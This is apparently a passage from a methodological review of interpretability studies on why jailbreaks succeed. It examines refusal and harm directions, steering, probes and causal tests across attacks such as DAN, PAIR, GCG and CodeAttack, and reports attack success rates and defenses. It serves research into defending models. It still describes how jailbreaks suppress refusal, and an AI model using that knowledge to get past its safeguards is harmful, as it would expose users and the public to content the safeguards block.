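These averages combine very different results for different families. On Vicuna 13B, the residual vector for distractors did no better than a random one (an ASR of 68% against 66%). The residual vectors for two jailbreaks that impose style rules (refusal suppression and one that bans punctuation and long words) still lowered the ASR to 20% and 10%. Both jailbreaks use the same template, which tells the model to answer "while following these rules" and then repeats the rules, so their effect could have a common source that other families lack.

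The second prediction fails. On the susceptible models, removing the harmfulness direction reduced the cosine similarities between jailbreak vectors by only a small fraction, so the vectors share something that the toy model leaves out.

Imprecision in h can't fully explain the Vicuna results, where steering got much worse while the cosines hardly moved. If h is a poor estimate of r̂, some of the refusal signal survives in the residual vectors and keeps them similar, but it should also keep them able to restore refusal. In the toy model, by the time h has removed enough of the refusal signal for steering to fail, the cosine has already dropped from 0.49 to below about 0.22.

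It is easy to repair the toy model by adding a second shared direction, s, that has no effect on refusal:

v_A = −0.7 r̂ + 1.0 s + 1.0 w_A

Here w_A is again specific to the family, and all the directions are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. The cosine between two families is now 1.49/2.49, or about 0.60, and it falls to 0.50 after removing r̂. The refusal scores are the same as before, so steering works with the whole vector but not with the residual vector. This is roughly the pattern on the Vicuna models, but in this example most of the similarity between families has nothing to do with why the jailbreaks succeed.

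In a real model, s could come from the shared baseline. The plain requests are short, direct questions, and most of the jailbreaks wrap the question in further instructions. Every jailbreak vector would then include a component for "no longer a short, direct question". That component wouldn't explain why residual vectors still work better than random ones on most of the models.

A more interesting candidate is a real step in the model's processing, such as treating the prompt as instructions to carry out. Ball and colleagues mention that the aim of following instructions may dominate even when the model represents a request as quite harmful. If several jailbreak families succeed by strengthening that step, it would be a shared cause in the full sense. The remaining effect of the residual vectors gives this idea some support, but that effect could also come from parts of the refusal signal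 that h does not capture.

The MPT result is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Removing h barely changed the steering, which might mean that jailbreaks of MPT don't depend on weakening harm recognition, or that h is a poor direction for that model. In the published example, adding h to a harmless question about peaceful advocacy made MPT respond that it could not advocate for any movement, but it then listed several peaceful methods. This looks more like a disclaimer than a refusal, though it is only one example.

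### What transfer is evidence for

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to illustrate what such experiments can show. If changing a model's activations changes whether it refuses, that shows the intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the intervention will stop new jailbreaks. They call a direction that can be used this way a control handle. Overstatement seems to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported.

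On their account, though, transfer across different kinds of data is some evidence that a direction is a stable variable the model itself uses. The cancellation experiment shows this kind of transfer. If each family lowered a separate refusal signal, we would not expect B's vector to restore the one that A had lowered. The results are therefore decent evidence that refusal in these models depends on a shared signal, that many jailbreaks lower it, and that raising it again restores refusal. They support the bottleneck hypothesis more than they support a shared upstream cause.

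*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* reports similar evidence from image-and-text models. Adding a jailbreak direction to harmful inputs that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused raised the attack success rate to as much as 80%, while a random direction never raised it above 2%. The researchers also estimated a direction from one category of harm at a time, such as privacy violations or violence, and used it for defense on four other categories. They interpreted the results as support for a transition from refusal to jailbreak that is general across the categories. But the directions come from samples sorted by outcome, so a common late stage is enough to explain these results.

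*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) points out that many different vectors can have the same effect. Let J be the matrix that translates a small change in the activations into a change in the output. If J v₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = J v, so the output can't distinguish v from v + v₀. In the toy model, u_B is like v₀ in that it has no effect on refusal. It could make up most of what jailbreak B does, and the cancellation test would not detect it.

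Their experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They cover traits such as formality and politeness rather than refusal, and in one case two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had about the same effect, perhaps only because neither had much effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that changing the prompts used to build a steering vector changed its direction, but the resulting vectors performed about equally well overall.

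There is also some direct evidence that jailbreak families differ in how they get past refusal. *HARC* (2026) measured separate directions for harm and refusal while models were writing their answers. DAN, a role-play jailbreak, activated the harm direction and suppressed the refusal direction. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, suppressed harm and activated refusal. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both. The active refusal signal under PAIR doesn't fit the toy model. However, *HARC* took each reading at the token where the signal peaked for that kind of prompt, so its results don't directly contradict measurements from the end of the instruction.

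*Minionese* finds that translation attacks alone can succeed in two ways. In some languages the model doesn't detect the harm, and in others it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. Adding a refusal signal might stop both kinds of attack, but better harm recognition would help only with the first.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, name Ball and colleagues among those who explain all jailbreaks by one change, and argue for explaining one prompt at a time. Their method takes a jailbroken prompt and replaces the value of one interpretable feature at one token with the corresponding value from the plain version of the prompt, repeating this until the model refuses. On a Llama model, this took about six replacements on average.

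A "Developer Mode" prompt had gotten a model to give instructions for buying illegal firearms, and two replacements in layer 11 were enough to stop the jailbreak. The first strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests. The second weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code, so the model may have been treating the prompt partly as a programming task. This is a single case, and Kumar and Ahuja admit that interpreting such features is error-prone. But a change like the second would be easy to miss in an average over hundreds of prompts.

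Ball and colleagues found signs in their own data that jailbreaks work by more than one mechanism. Distractors and a jailbreak that asks for poems lowered the harmfulness signal the most, yet on Vicuna 13B the poems succeeded on only 33% of requests, while the Machiavelli role-play succeeded on 97%. On Qwen, an "evil confidant" role-play lowered the signal much less and still succeeded on 96%. These mismatches are weaker evidence against a single mechanism than they appear, because the researchers measured the signal only on successful examples, where its average size needn't track how often a jailbreak succeeds. They still conclude that suppressing the harmfulness signal is probably not the only mechanism, and add that a single contrast between harmful and harmless prompts may not capture everything the model represents about harm.

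They also caution that other kinds of jailbreak may work quite differently. Their example is many-shot jailbreaking, which fills one long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The experiment also barely covers encoding, which may well have an upstream cause of its own, since it could keep a model from recognizing harm. They left out the two standard text encodings, base64 and rot13. They built no vectors for two milder disguises, deleting the vowels and replacing letters with symbols, because these worked too rarely on every model. For a third, which passes the request off as text that the model itself has abbreviated, they built a vector only on MPT.

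## Checking where in the model the similarity was measured

To compare jailbreaks inside a model, a researcher has to choose which token to look at, which components to measure, and which direction to measure along. These choices can determine the result in advance. If activations at the chosen place depend mainly on whether the model is about to refuse, any two successful jailbreaks will look alike there, as they do at the output, because the model refuses in neither case. Papers usually state all three choices in their methods sections, so a reader can check them without rerunning the experiments.

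### Which token

Chat software wraps each request in a template before passing it to the model, adding a few special tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn. Attention can carry information from the whole request to both the last token of the request and the last token of the template. Researchers have mostly taken their measurements at the last token of the template.

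*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares the two positions in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The researchers first deleted the template tokens that follow the request. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2, and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2. This suggests that the models compute part of the decision to refuse while processing the template. But they still refused most of the harmful requests, and a prompt without its usual ending is also unusual input, which could weaken refusal for other reasons.

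The next step was to find out what each position represents. Ordinary prompts can't show this, because the model refuses nearly all the harmful ones and answers nearly all the harmless ones. The researchers therefore collected exceptions: harmful requests that the model answers, and harmless ones that it refuses, such as a question about how to "strangle" options (a term from financial trading). They scored each exception at every layer with

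s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen token, μ₁ is its average over refused harmful requests, and μ₂ is its average over answered harmless ones. If the two cosines are 0.7 and 0.5, the score is 0.2, and the prompt counts as closer to the refused harmful group. On average, the exceptions came out like this:

| Exception | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the template |
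|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

So prompts group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's decision at the end of the template, though on Llama 2 the grouping by decision appears only in the later layers. The researchers also tried the neighboring tokens, and both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the request.

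The position affects the measured similarity even without a jailbreak. On Qwen2, the researchers computed separate directions for different categories of harm. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence, read at the end of the request, had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for the other categories. The same average for the refusal directions, read at the end of the template, was 0.89. This fits the bottleneck hypothesis, and it means that studies of jailbreaks at the later position have a high baseline of similarity.

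### A test that separates harm from refusal

Clustering shows only correlation, so the researchers also tested for causal effects by steering the model's activations. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Because both directions produce refusals, counting refusals can't show that they do different things.

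The researchers avoided this problem by adding a question after the request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and telling the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the right reply is now "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. A direction that makes the request seem more harmful should change the reply to "Certainly", while one that only promotes refusal should leave it at "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

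This is good evidence for two distinct representations, but the main comparison added the two directions to different sets of tokens. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the extra question, and the refusal direction to every token, including the template. They explain in an appendix that the refusal direction had almost no effect on Qwen2 when they added it only to the earlier tokens. That result is arguably better evidence than the main comparison, because the harmfulness direction does change the model's judgment at those tokens. But it could also mean that a vector taken from the template doesn't work elsewhere in the prompt.

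They call the work an "existence proof" and note that they tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### The same jailbreaks at two positions

For optimized suffixes, persuasion and templates (which wrap the request in a persona or a scenario), the researchers averaged the score s over all layers at each position. At the end of the template, successful jailbreaks generally had a negative score, which means they resembled harmless requests that the model answered. Other studies have reported this kind of similarity as a mechanism, but the researchers point out that it "may simply stem from both being accepted by the model".

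At the end of the request, the families differ. The researchers built a detector, Latent Guard, that flags a prompt as harmful if its average score at that position is positive. Its accuracy on successful jailbreaks therefore shows how often the harmfulness signal survived:

| Model | Optimized suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
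| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Suffixes rarely hid the harm from any of the models. Persuasion hid it in a quarter to more than half of cases, and templates hid it on Qwen2 but not on the Llama models. A study that measured only at the last template token would have missed these differences.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. With Llama 3 or Qwen2, the detector flagged only about a third of the unsafe messages in ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. The researchers attribute this to the text being unlike the examples they used to build the detector. A negative score on a persuasive prompt might likewise mean that the prompt's style is unfamiliar, and the model may still recognize the harm. The position also isn't equivalent across jailbreak families, since in the published examples the template jailbreak ends with the plain request and the suffix jailbreak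 ends with gibberish.

### Which components

*JailbreakScope* looks for the attention heads and MLPs that matter most for safety and asks what jailbreaks do to them. Its five models are Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B. (An earlier paper by the same seven researchers, *JailbreakLens*, has nearly the same subtitle. The newer one is probably a later version, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation.)

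The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read the residual stream, to tell harmful prompts from safe ones. They then found the words that best match the two ends of the probe's direction. For Llama 2 7B these are "Sorry" and "Sure". Each component gets a refusal score

rs = c · w(Sorry) − c · w(Sure)

where c is what the component adds to the residual stream and w is the vector the model uses to score a word at the output. The researchers ranked the components and kept those above the largest gap in the ranking. For Llama 2 7B, this gave one refusal head in layer 21, one affirmation head in layer 26, and the MLP in layer 22.

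This score counts only a component's direct contribution to the output words. If a head in layer 8 detects harm and passes the information to a head in layer 21, which writes "Sorry", the refusal depends on both heads, but the one in layer 8 scores about zero. This makes it unsurprising that most of the important components were found in the later layers.

The selection also makes a shift under jailbreaks likely. Leaving aside the model's final normalization, the scores of all components, plus a small contribution from the input, add up to the output's preference for "Sorry" over "Sure". Suppose three components contribute 5, 2 and 1, for a total of 8. A jailbreak that brings the total to −1 has to remove 9, and the total would fall most if the component contributing 5 dropped to zero. But no particular component has to change, so checking which ones did is useful.

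The researchers conclude that all the attacks suppress the refusal components and strengthen the affirmation components. Here are their results for the two heads in Llama 2 7B, scaled so that the refusal head is at 1 on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head is at 1 on safe ones:

| Prompt | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Safe request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
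| DeepInception (layered fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting inside a scenario) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (encryption) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzzer (mutated templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GCG (optimized suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR (rewriting by a second model) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

(For DeepInception's effect on the refusal head, the text gives 0.9997 and the table 0.0997. The text calls the suppression complete, so the table is presumably right.)

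The affirmation head did become more active for every attack on every model, though sometimes only slightly. The claim about refusal is too strong, because in 8 of the 35 combinations of attack and model, the refusal head kept at least 98% of its normal activation, and in two of those its activation was slightly above normal. Four of the eight are on Vicuna 7B. The MLP in layer 22 has exceptions too, since it still favored refusal under AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer.

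These exceptions are more informative than the general pattern because the method measures late components, where similarity should be easiest to find, and the attacks still differ. On Llama 2 7B, GCG and PAIR activate the affirmation head without suppressing the refusal head, while GPTFuzzer does roughly the opposite. If the GCG and PAIR prompts did get the model to answer, suppressing that refusal head isn't necessary for a jailbreak. The attacks might still share a cause earlier in the model, which this method couldn't detect.

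The probe results raise a similar problem. The probes classified most attacks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, from which the researchers infer that the attacks share a core mechanism, deceiving the model's perception of harm. But on Llama 2 7B the probes approach 99% accuracy only from about the tenth layer on, so the similarity appears where they are least reliable. The attacks diverge in the last ten layers or so, where the probes still classify ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception as safe but classify AutoDAN and PAIR as harmful.

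The probes also read the last token of the prompt, and two of the three kinds have directions that translate into words such as "Sure", "Sorry" and "cannot". The researchers take these words as confirmation that the probes found a concept of safety, but a direction for refusal would produce the same words. They do caution that a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model relies on the distinction the probe draws.

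### Which target

The third choice is the direction along which a study measures success. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, propose that harmful prompts are surrounded by "refusal-escape directions", small changes to the input that move the model toward answering without changing how harmful it takes the request to be. To define them:

1. Write the prompt's token vectors as one long list of numbers, X.
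2. Choose a target y, a direction in the model's final state that points from refusing to answering.
3. Compute g = Jᵀy, where J translates small changes in X into changes in the final state. Each entry of g shows how strongly one number in the prompt moves the model toward answering.
4. Choose a direction u, of length one, for input changes that alter the prompt's perceived harmfulness, and remove it: R = g − (g · u) u.

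What remains, R, is the refusal-escape direction. (The theory allows several directions for y and u, but the experiments use one of each.)

Chen and colleagues then trace R to its sources. They carry u forward through the model to the final state and scale it to length one, which gives u_T. The part of the target that doesn't lie along u_T, y − (y · u_T) u_T, is the "terminal source", which they interpret as a side channel that affects whether the model answers without passing through its perception of harm. Each earlier operation can contribute a "leakage source", which arises when the harm-related part of the target, traced back through that operation, no longer lies entirely along the harm direction. The contributions from normalization, attention, MLPs, residual connections and the terminal source add up exactly to R when traced back to the input.

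The experiment covers five models (Qwen3 4B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B) and five attacks (GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, TAP and ReNeLLM). For each combination of model and attack, the researchers collected 100 pairs, each with a harmful prompt the model refused and a version of it that succeeded as a jailbreak. They lined up the tokens of each pair, filled the gaps with zeros, and took measurements at four points along a straight line from one prompt to the other.

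Across models and attacks, the refusal-escape direction accounted for nearly all of the local movement toward answering, with a ratio close to 1. Of the contributions, the terminal source aligned most consistently with that movement. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks exploit directions already present around the harmful prompt, especially this side channel. If they are right, the side channel is a candidate for a common mechanism.

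### How much of the alignment follows from the setup

The target y is different for each pair. It comes from v = ℓ_a − ℓ_r, the difference between the model's word scores (logits) for the answered prompt and for the refused one. The researchers model these scores as ℓ = W h + b, where h is the final state at the last token, and point the target along Wᵀv. The total movement along the target, up to a positive scale factor, is then

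(Wᵀv) · (h_a − h_r) = v · W(h_a − h_r) = v · v

The total is positive whenever the two prompts lead to different word scores. A request for a cake recipe and a request for a train timetable would also show movement toward the "answering" end of their own target, so a positive total is no evidence about jailbreaks.

The harm direction, u, also comes from the target. The researchers assume that whether the model answers the plain harmful prompt depends mainly on perceived harm, so they set u along the g computed at that prompt. This makes R zero at that prompt by construction. To cover the jailbreak's extra tokens, they extend u with zeros at the new positions.

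For example, let the request be one number and the added text another. With only the request, g = (3) and u = (1), so R = 0. With the added position, suppose g = (3, 2). Since u = (1, 0), R = (0, 2). An attack that only adds text changes the input by (0, 1). Its effect is 2 according to both g and R, so the ratio is 1.

The same happens with real prompts. GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer keep the original request, so the change from one prompt to the other has no component along u. Their ratios have to be 1, apart from small differences in how the text splits into tokens where old and new text meet. TAP and ReNeLLM rewrite the request, so their ratios could have differed from 1 and carry some information. The setup also treats all added text as irrelevant to harm, even text that makes the request harmless, such as "how to stop a thief who wants to" in front of "steal a car".

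The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, so if the final state has 4,096 dimensions, removing a random direction leaves on average 99.98% of the target's squared length. The terminal source would then be nearly identical to the target. Since the movement along the target is positive overall, the movement's alignment with the terminal source would be positive too. The sampling also favors this result, because the four points come from the stretch of the path where the target signal rises to its final level.

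However, u_T is derived from y rather than random, and the two must have a positive cosine at the plain prompt. A cosine of 0.5 would still leave 75% of the squared length in the terminal source, but a cosine of 0.95 would leave only about 10%. The paper doesn't report the overlap, so we can't calculate how much of the result comes from the setup. The consistently positive alignment is some evidence that the overlap isn't extreme, but weak evidence that successful jailbreaks use a common side channel.

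Chen and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their appendix. They describe their choices as one controlled way of applying the theory. For future work, they propose using targets that don't depend on the individual pair, adding comparisons with failed attacks and harmless edits, and testing whether suppressing these directions reduces jailbreak success.

Parts of the paper don't depend on the target. The decomposition is exact for any choice of y and u. The researchers also had a separate model judge the outputs along the path from plain prompt to jailbreak. On the Qwen3 models, it counted many cases as successful within the first 5% of the path, while on Llama and Gemma success typically came between 20% and 60%. GCG's successes were more spread out than those of the other attacks. The intermediate points are blends of token vectors that no user could type, but these differences at least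 measure what the models did.

### Questions for a methods section

1. Which token did the researchers read? At the last token of the template, prompts tend to group by whether the model refuses. Look for the same analysis at the end of the request.
2. Do the data include harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused? Without them, a "harmfulness" direction may just be a refusal direction.
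3. How did the researchers pick the components? A ranking by direct effect on words like "Sorry" favors late layers. Replacing a component's output and observing the model's behavior, as Chowdhury and colleagues did for role-play, can find earlier ones.
4. Did the target come from the same outcomes that the study wants to explain? Imagine replacing each pair with two harmless prompts that get different answers. If the result would still hold, it isn't about jailbreaks.
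5. If the study removes a direction and finds that most of the effect remains, how much would remain after removing a random one?
6. Where the summary refers to "all" attacks, does every row of the results table agree?

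## Tests that can show a shared cause

Measuring at the right token and layer can show that jailbreaks look alike at an early stage, but not that this similarity is why they succeed. Showing that requires a test that would give different results if the jailbreaks shared a cause than if they shared only a final stage. There are three options, from weakest to strongest: trying a probe on a jailbreak family it wasn't trained on, holding an upstream step at its normal value, and looking for a double dissociation, in which one intervention stops only one family and a second stops only another.

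### Trying a probe on an unseen family

One test is to train a probe on an early layer to tell successful role-play, persuasion and suffix prompts from failed ones, then try it on ciphers. The probe should still predict which ciphers succeed if all four families disturb the same early step, but should do little better than guessing if each family has its own cause. A probe on a late layer can't distinguish these hypotheses, because it can detect the refusal signal itself and should therefore transfer under either one.

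A different problem with early-layer probes is that they may detect a prompt's topic rather than its harmfulness. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) checked for this using AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Its early-layer probe scored only 0.643 on harmful versus harmless prompts, but 0.866 on telling apart two collections of harmless prompts. The paper therefore calls the probe substantially a topic detector.

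The same worry applies to *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026). It reports that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts become separable in early layers, and suggests that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after it reads the input. But a long role-play script would be easy to distinguish from an ordinary question even if the model did not encode intent. The paper also compares jailbreaks with harmless prompts, but the test requires comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones.

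Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On attacks included in the training data, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. The team then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn. On the missing attack, average accuracy was mostly below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as lacking explicit safety training. They concluded that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features.

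This result is surprising under either hypothesis. The probes read the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers, so their input included the late refusal signal. If that signal is common to most jailbreaks, as Ball and colleagues' cancellation experiment suggests, the probes should have transferred reasonably well.

The probes may have transferred poorly because they learned to recognize the attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median attack succeeded on 4% of requests and the best one on 40%. In a hypothetical dataset with one attack of each kind and 300 prompts per attack, the better attack would have 120 successes and 180 failures, and the weaker one 12 and 288. The researchers balanced successes and failures, which here would mean keeping all 132 successes and drawing 132 failures at random, about 51 from the better attack and 81 from the weaker one. A probe that predicts success for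 every prompt from the better attack and failure for every prompt from the weaker one would be right in 120 + 81 of 264 cases, or 76%, without having learned anything about why either attack works. It would have no basis for judging a third attack, so its poor transfer would be little evidence about mechanisms.

The probes can't have learned only this, because steering with the nonlinear ones changed how often the models complied with plain harmful requests. Kirch and colleagues also accept that there may be universal features their probes couldn't capture.

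Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment directly. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tried something similar with a classifier that reads the prompt's text instead of the model's activations. The more distinct an unseen jailbreak type's strategy was, the less likely the classifier was to detect it. *BASIS* (2026) found much better transfer for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model processes. Probes trained on one of six injection types worked on the other five, though a probe trained on a mixture of all six made far smaller errors. But these probes only detect whether an injection is present, which doesn't explain why it succeeds.

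### Holding an upstream step at its normal value

A probe only observes, so even perfect transfer from an early layer could reflect a disturbance that plays no part in the jailbreak's success. The next test intervenes:

1. Choose a candidate step, such as harm recognition.
2. Run the plain harmful request and record the value of that step.
3. Run the jailbroken version, but hold the step at the recorded value.
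4. Let everything downstream, including the refusal stage, compute its result as usual.
5. Repeat with other families and count how many jailbreaks now end in refusal.

To see what the two hypotheses predict, take a toy model in which the refusal score is harm recognition multiplied by a "link", which stands for how well recognition gets through to refusal. Both are 1 on a plain harmful request, and the model refuses if the score is at least 0.5. The numbers are invented:

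| Jailbreak | Harm recognition | Link | Refusal score | Score with recognition held at 1 | Score with link held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Persuasion | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Role-play | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Holding harm recognition at 1 stops the cipher and the persuasive prompt from working, so these two jailbreaks share a cause. It has no effect on role-play, which shares only the low refusal score with them.

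Holding a step at its normal value is a better test than subtracting one jailbreak's vector from another, because subtraction can raise the refusal score no matter what lowered it. Holding a step has no effect on a jailbreak that never changed that step, provided the value is the normal one. If the experimenter set harm recognition to 2 instead, the role-play jailbreak would also fail (2 × 0.3 = 0.6), even though it never changed harm recognition.

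In a real model the step is a set of activations, which may contain part of the refusal signal. Restoring them would then restore refusal directly, and every jailbreak family would fail whether or not they share a cause. The intervention might also garble the output, so it's important to count refusals and not just failed jailbreaks. With ciphers, the plain and encoded requests have different tokens, so it isn't obvious where to put the recorded value.

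The test can also miss a real cause. If a jailbreak makes harm recognition and the link both fall to 0.3, its refusal score is 0.09. Holding recognition at 1 raises the score only to 0.3, so the model still answers.

Chowdhury and colleagues intervened in this way on particular attention heads, but only for role-play jailbreaks. Testing for a shared cause would require holding the same heads at their normal output during persuasion, cipher and suffix attacks as well.

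### Screening off

Now suppose the experimenter holds the refusal score itself at 1. All three jailbreaks in the table fail, although they don't all have the same cause.

The concept that applies here is screening off. The refusal signal R screens off the jailbreak J from the outcome Y if, once we know R, knowing which jailbreak produced it doesn't help us predict Y:

Pr(Y | R, J) = Pr(Y | R)

In the table, persuasion and role-play both have a refusal score of 0.3, and the model processes them the same way from there on. If the equation holds in a real model for every jailbreak tested, and fixing R at its normal value also stops them all, then R is a bottleneck that accounts for their whole effect. But the equation doesn't include what lowered R, so it can hold whether the jailbreaks have one upstream cause or several.

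Reichenbach used the same term for a different structure, in which a common cause screens off its effects from each other. Say a cipher and a role-play prompt each succeed on 40 of 100 requests. If their successes were independent, we'd expect both to succeed on 16 requests, but we find 25. We then divide the requests by how strongly the model recognizes the harm in the plain version:

| Harm recognition | Requests | Cipher succeeds | Role-play succeeds | Both succeed, if independent |
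|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 35 | 35 | 24.5 |
| Strong | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Within each group, the two jailbreaks succeed independently, and the expected overlaps add up to the 25 we observed. Harm recognition therefore screens off the two jailbreaks from each other. But the strength of the model's refusal on the plain requests might divide the requests into the same groups, and then it would screen off the correlation equally well. The researcher still has to intervene to find out whether harm recognition or refusal strength matters.

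### Double dissociation

The term "double dissociation" comes from neuropsychology. If one patient can understand speech but not produce it, and another can produce it but not understand it, the two abilities probably depend on at least partly separate processes. For jailbreaks, a double dissociation means that one intervention stops family A but not B, while another stops B but not A. In the toy model, holding harm recognition stops the cipher but not role-play, and holding the link stops role-play but not the cipher.

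A one-way result is much weaker evidence of separate mechanisms. Suppose two jailbreaks lower the output of the same step, one to 0.1 and the other to 0.4, and the model refuses when the output is at least 0.5. An intervention that adds 0.2 stops the second jailbreak but not the first, even though they differ only in strength. Adding a fixed amount to that step can't stop the stronger jailbreak without also stopping the weaker one. So if another intervention stops only the stronger one, a difference in strength on one step can't explain both results.

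Unlike the other tests, looking for a double dissociation mainly provides evidence against a shared cause. Researchers who don't find one may not have tried the right interventions.

A double dissociation can also mislead when the interventions act too early. A filter that deletes gibberish stops only optimized suffixes, and a program that decodes ciphers stops only ciphers. If neither were blocked, both attacks might still work by weakening harm recognition, which would be a shared cause. The dissociation shows that the attacks' routes are separate at the point of intervention, but they may merge before they reach refusal.

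### Harm and refusal signals in three jailbreaks

The differences between DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack that *HARC* reported in July 2026 resemble a double dissociation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers took a harm direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the template tokens after it, the two positions that Zhao and colleagues had distinguished. They then measured successful jailbreak prompts along both directions in layer 27 of 32:

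| Jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (role-play) | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR (rewriting by a second model) | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack (request hidden in code) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

These readings come from the prompt, before the model starts its answer. PAIR is therefore a counterexample to the idea that every successful jailbreak leaves a weak refusal signal at the end of the prompt. The paper's list of contributions nevertheless describes successful attacks as suppressing the refusal direction. The abstract describes them as suppressing either refusal or harm, which fits the measurements better.

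The pattern is only a correlation. A real double dissociation would require restoring the refusal signal and finding that DAN fails but PAIR doesn't, then restoring the harm signal and finding the reverse. The pattern also comes from a very late layer. On this model, the harm and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and separate most clearly from about layer 20 to layer 28, so the contrast between DAN and PAIR could be specific to the final stage of processing.

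Readings from other layers make that somewhat less likely. PAIR's harm signal on Llama is negative in nearly every layer, including the first few, and CodeAttack's stays near zero throughout. But readings from the first layers may reflect little more than the wording of the prompts. On the second main model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the harm and refusal directions are close to perpendicular at most depths, but the attacks differ less clearly, since DAN and PAIR both have moderate to high readings on both directions in the main comparison.

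The researchers also measured harm and refusal signals while the model was answering. For the harm direction, they averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of each answer and compared harmful answers with harmless ones. For the refusal direction, they compared refusals with harmful answers obtained by ablating the original refusal direction. Both signals were now strong under DAN and PAIR and moderate under CodeAttack. The researchers conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it writes it, even if it missed the harm in the prompt, but that the refusal signal comes too late to change the answer.

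That conclusion is plausible and matters for defenses, but it isn't evidence of a shared cause. DAN and PAIR group with other harmful answers at this stage, but the model would probably represent texts with similar harmful content similarly, whatever had led it to write them.

### Training the two signals together

If jailbreaks work by separating harm recognition from refusal, training the model to activate both together should stop them. The researchers tried this by fine-tuning small adapters, amounting to about 1% of the model's parameters, with a loss that penalizes weak signals on harmful prompts:

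L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions, and m is 0.5. A DAN-like prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a loss of 0 for harm and 0.4 for refusal, so training pushes p_ref up. For harmless prompts, the loss penalizes any positive value of either cosine. Training also applies the same loss to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two more terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its behavior on harmless ones close to the original.

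The method's full name is Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, but its formula raises each signal separately, without making either depend on the other. The paper acknowledges that the coupling is indirect.

The average attack success rate (ASR) fell 4.67-fold on Llama and 4.75-fold on Qwen:

| Attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
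| PAP (persuasion) | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| DeepInception (layered fiction) | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |

(These figures are a judge's average score from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They measure how harmful the answers were, and not what share of the attacks succeeded.)

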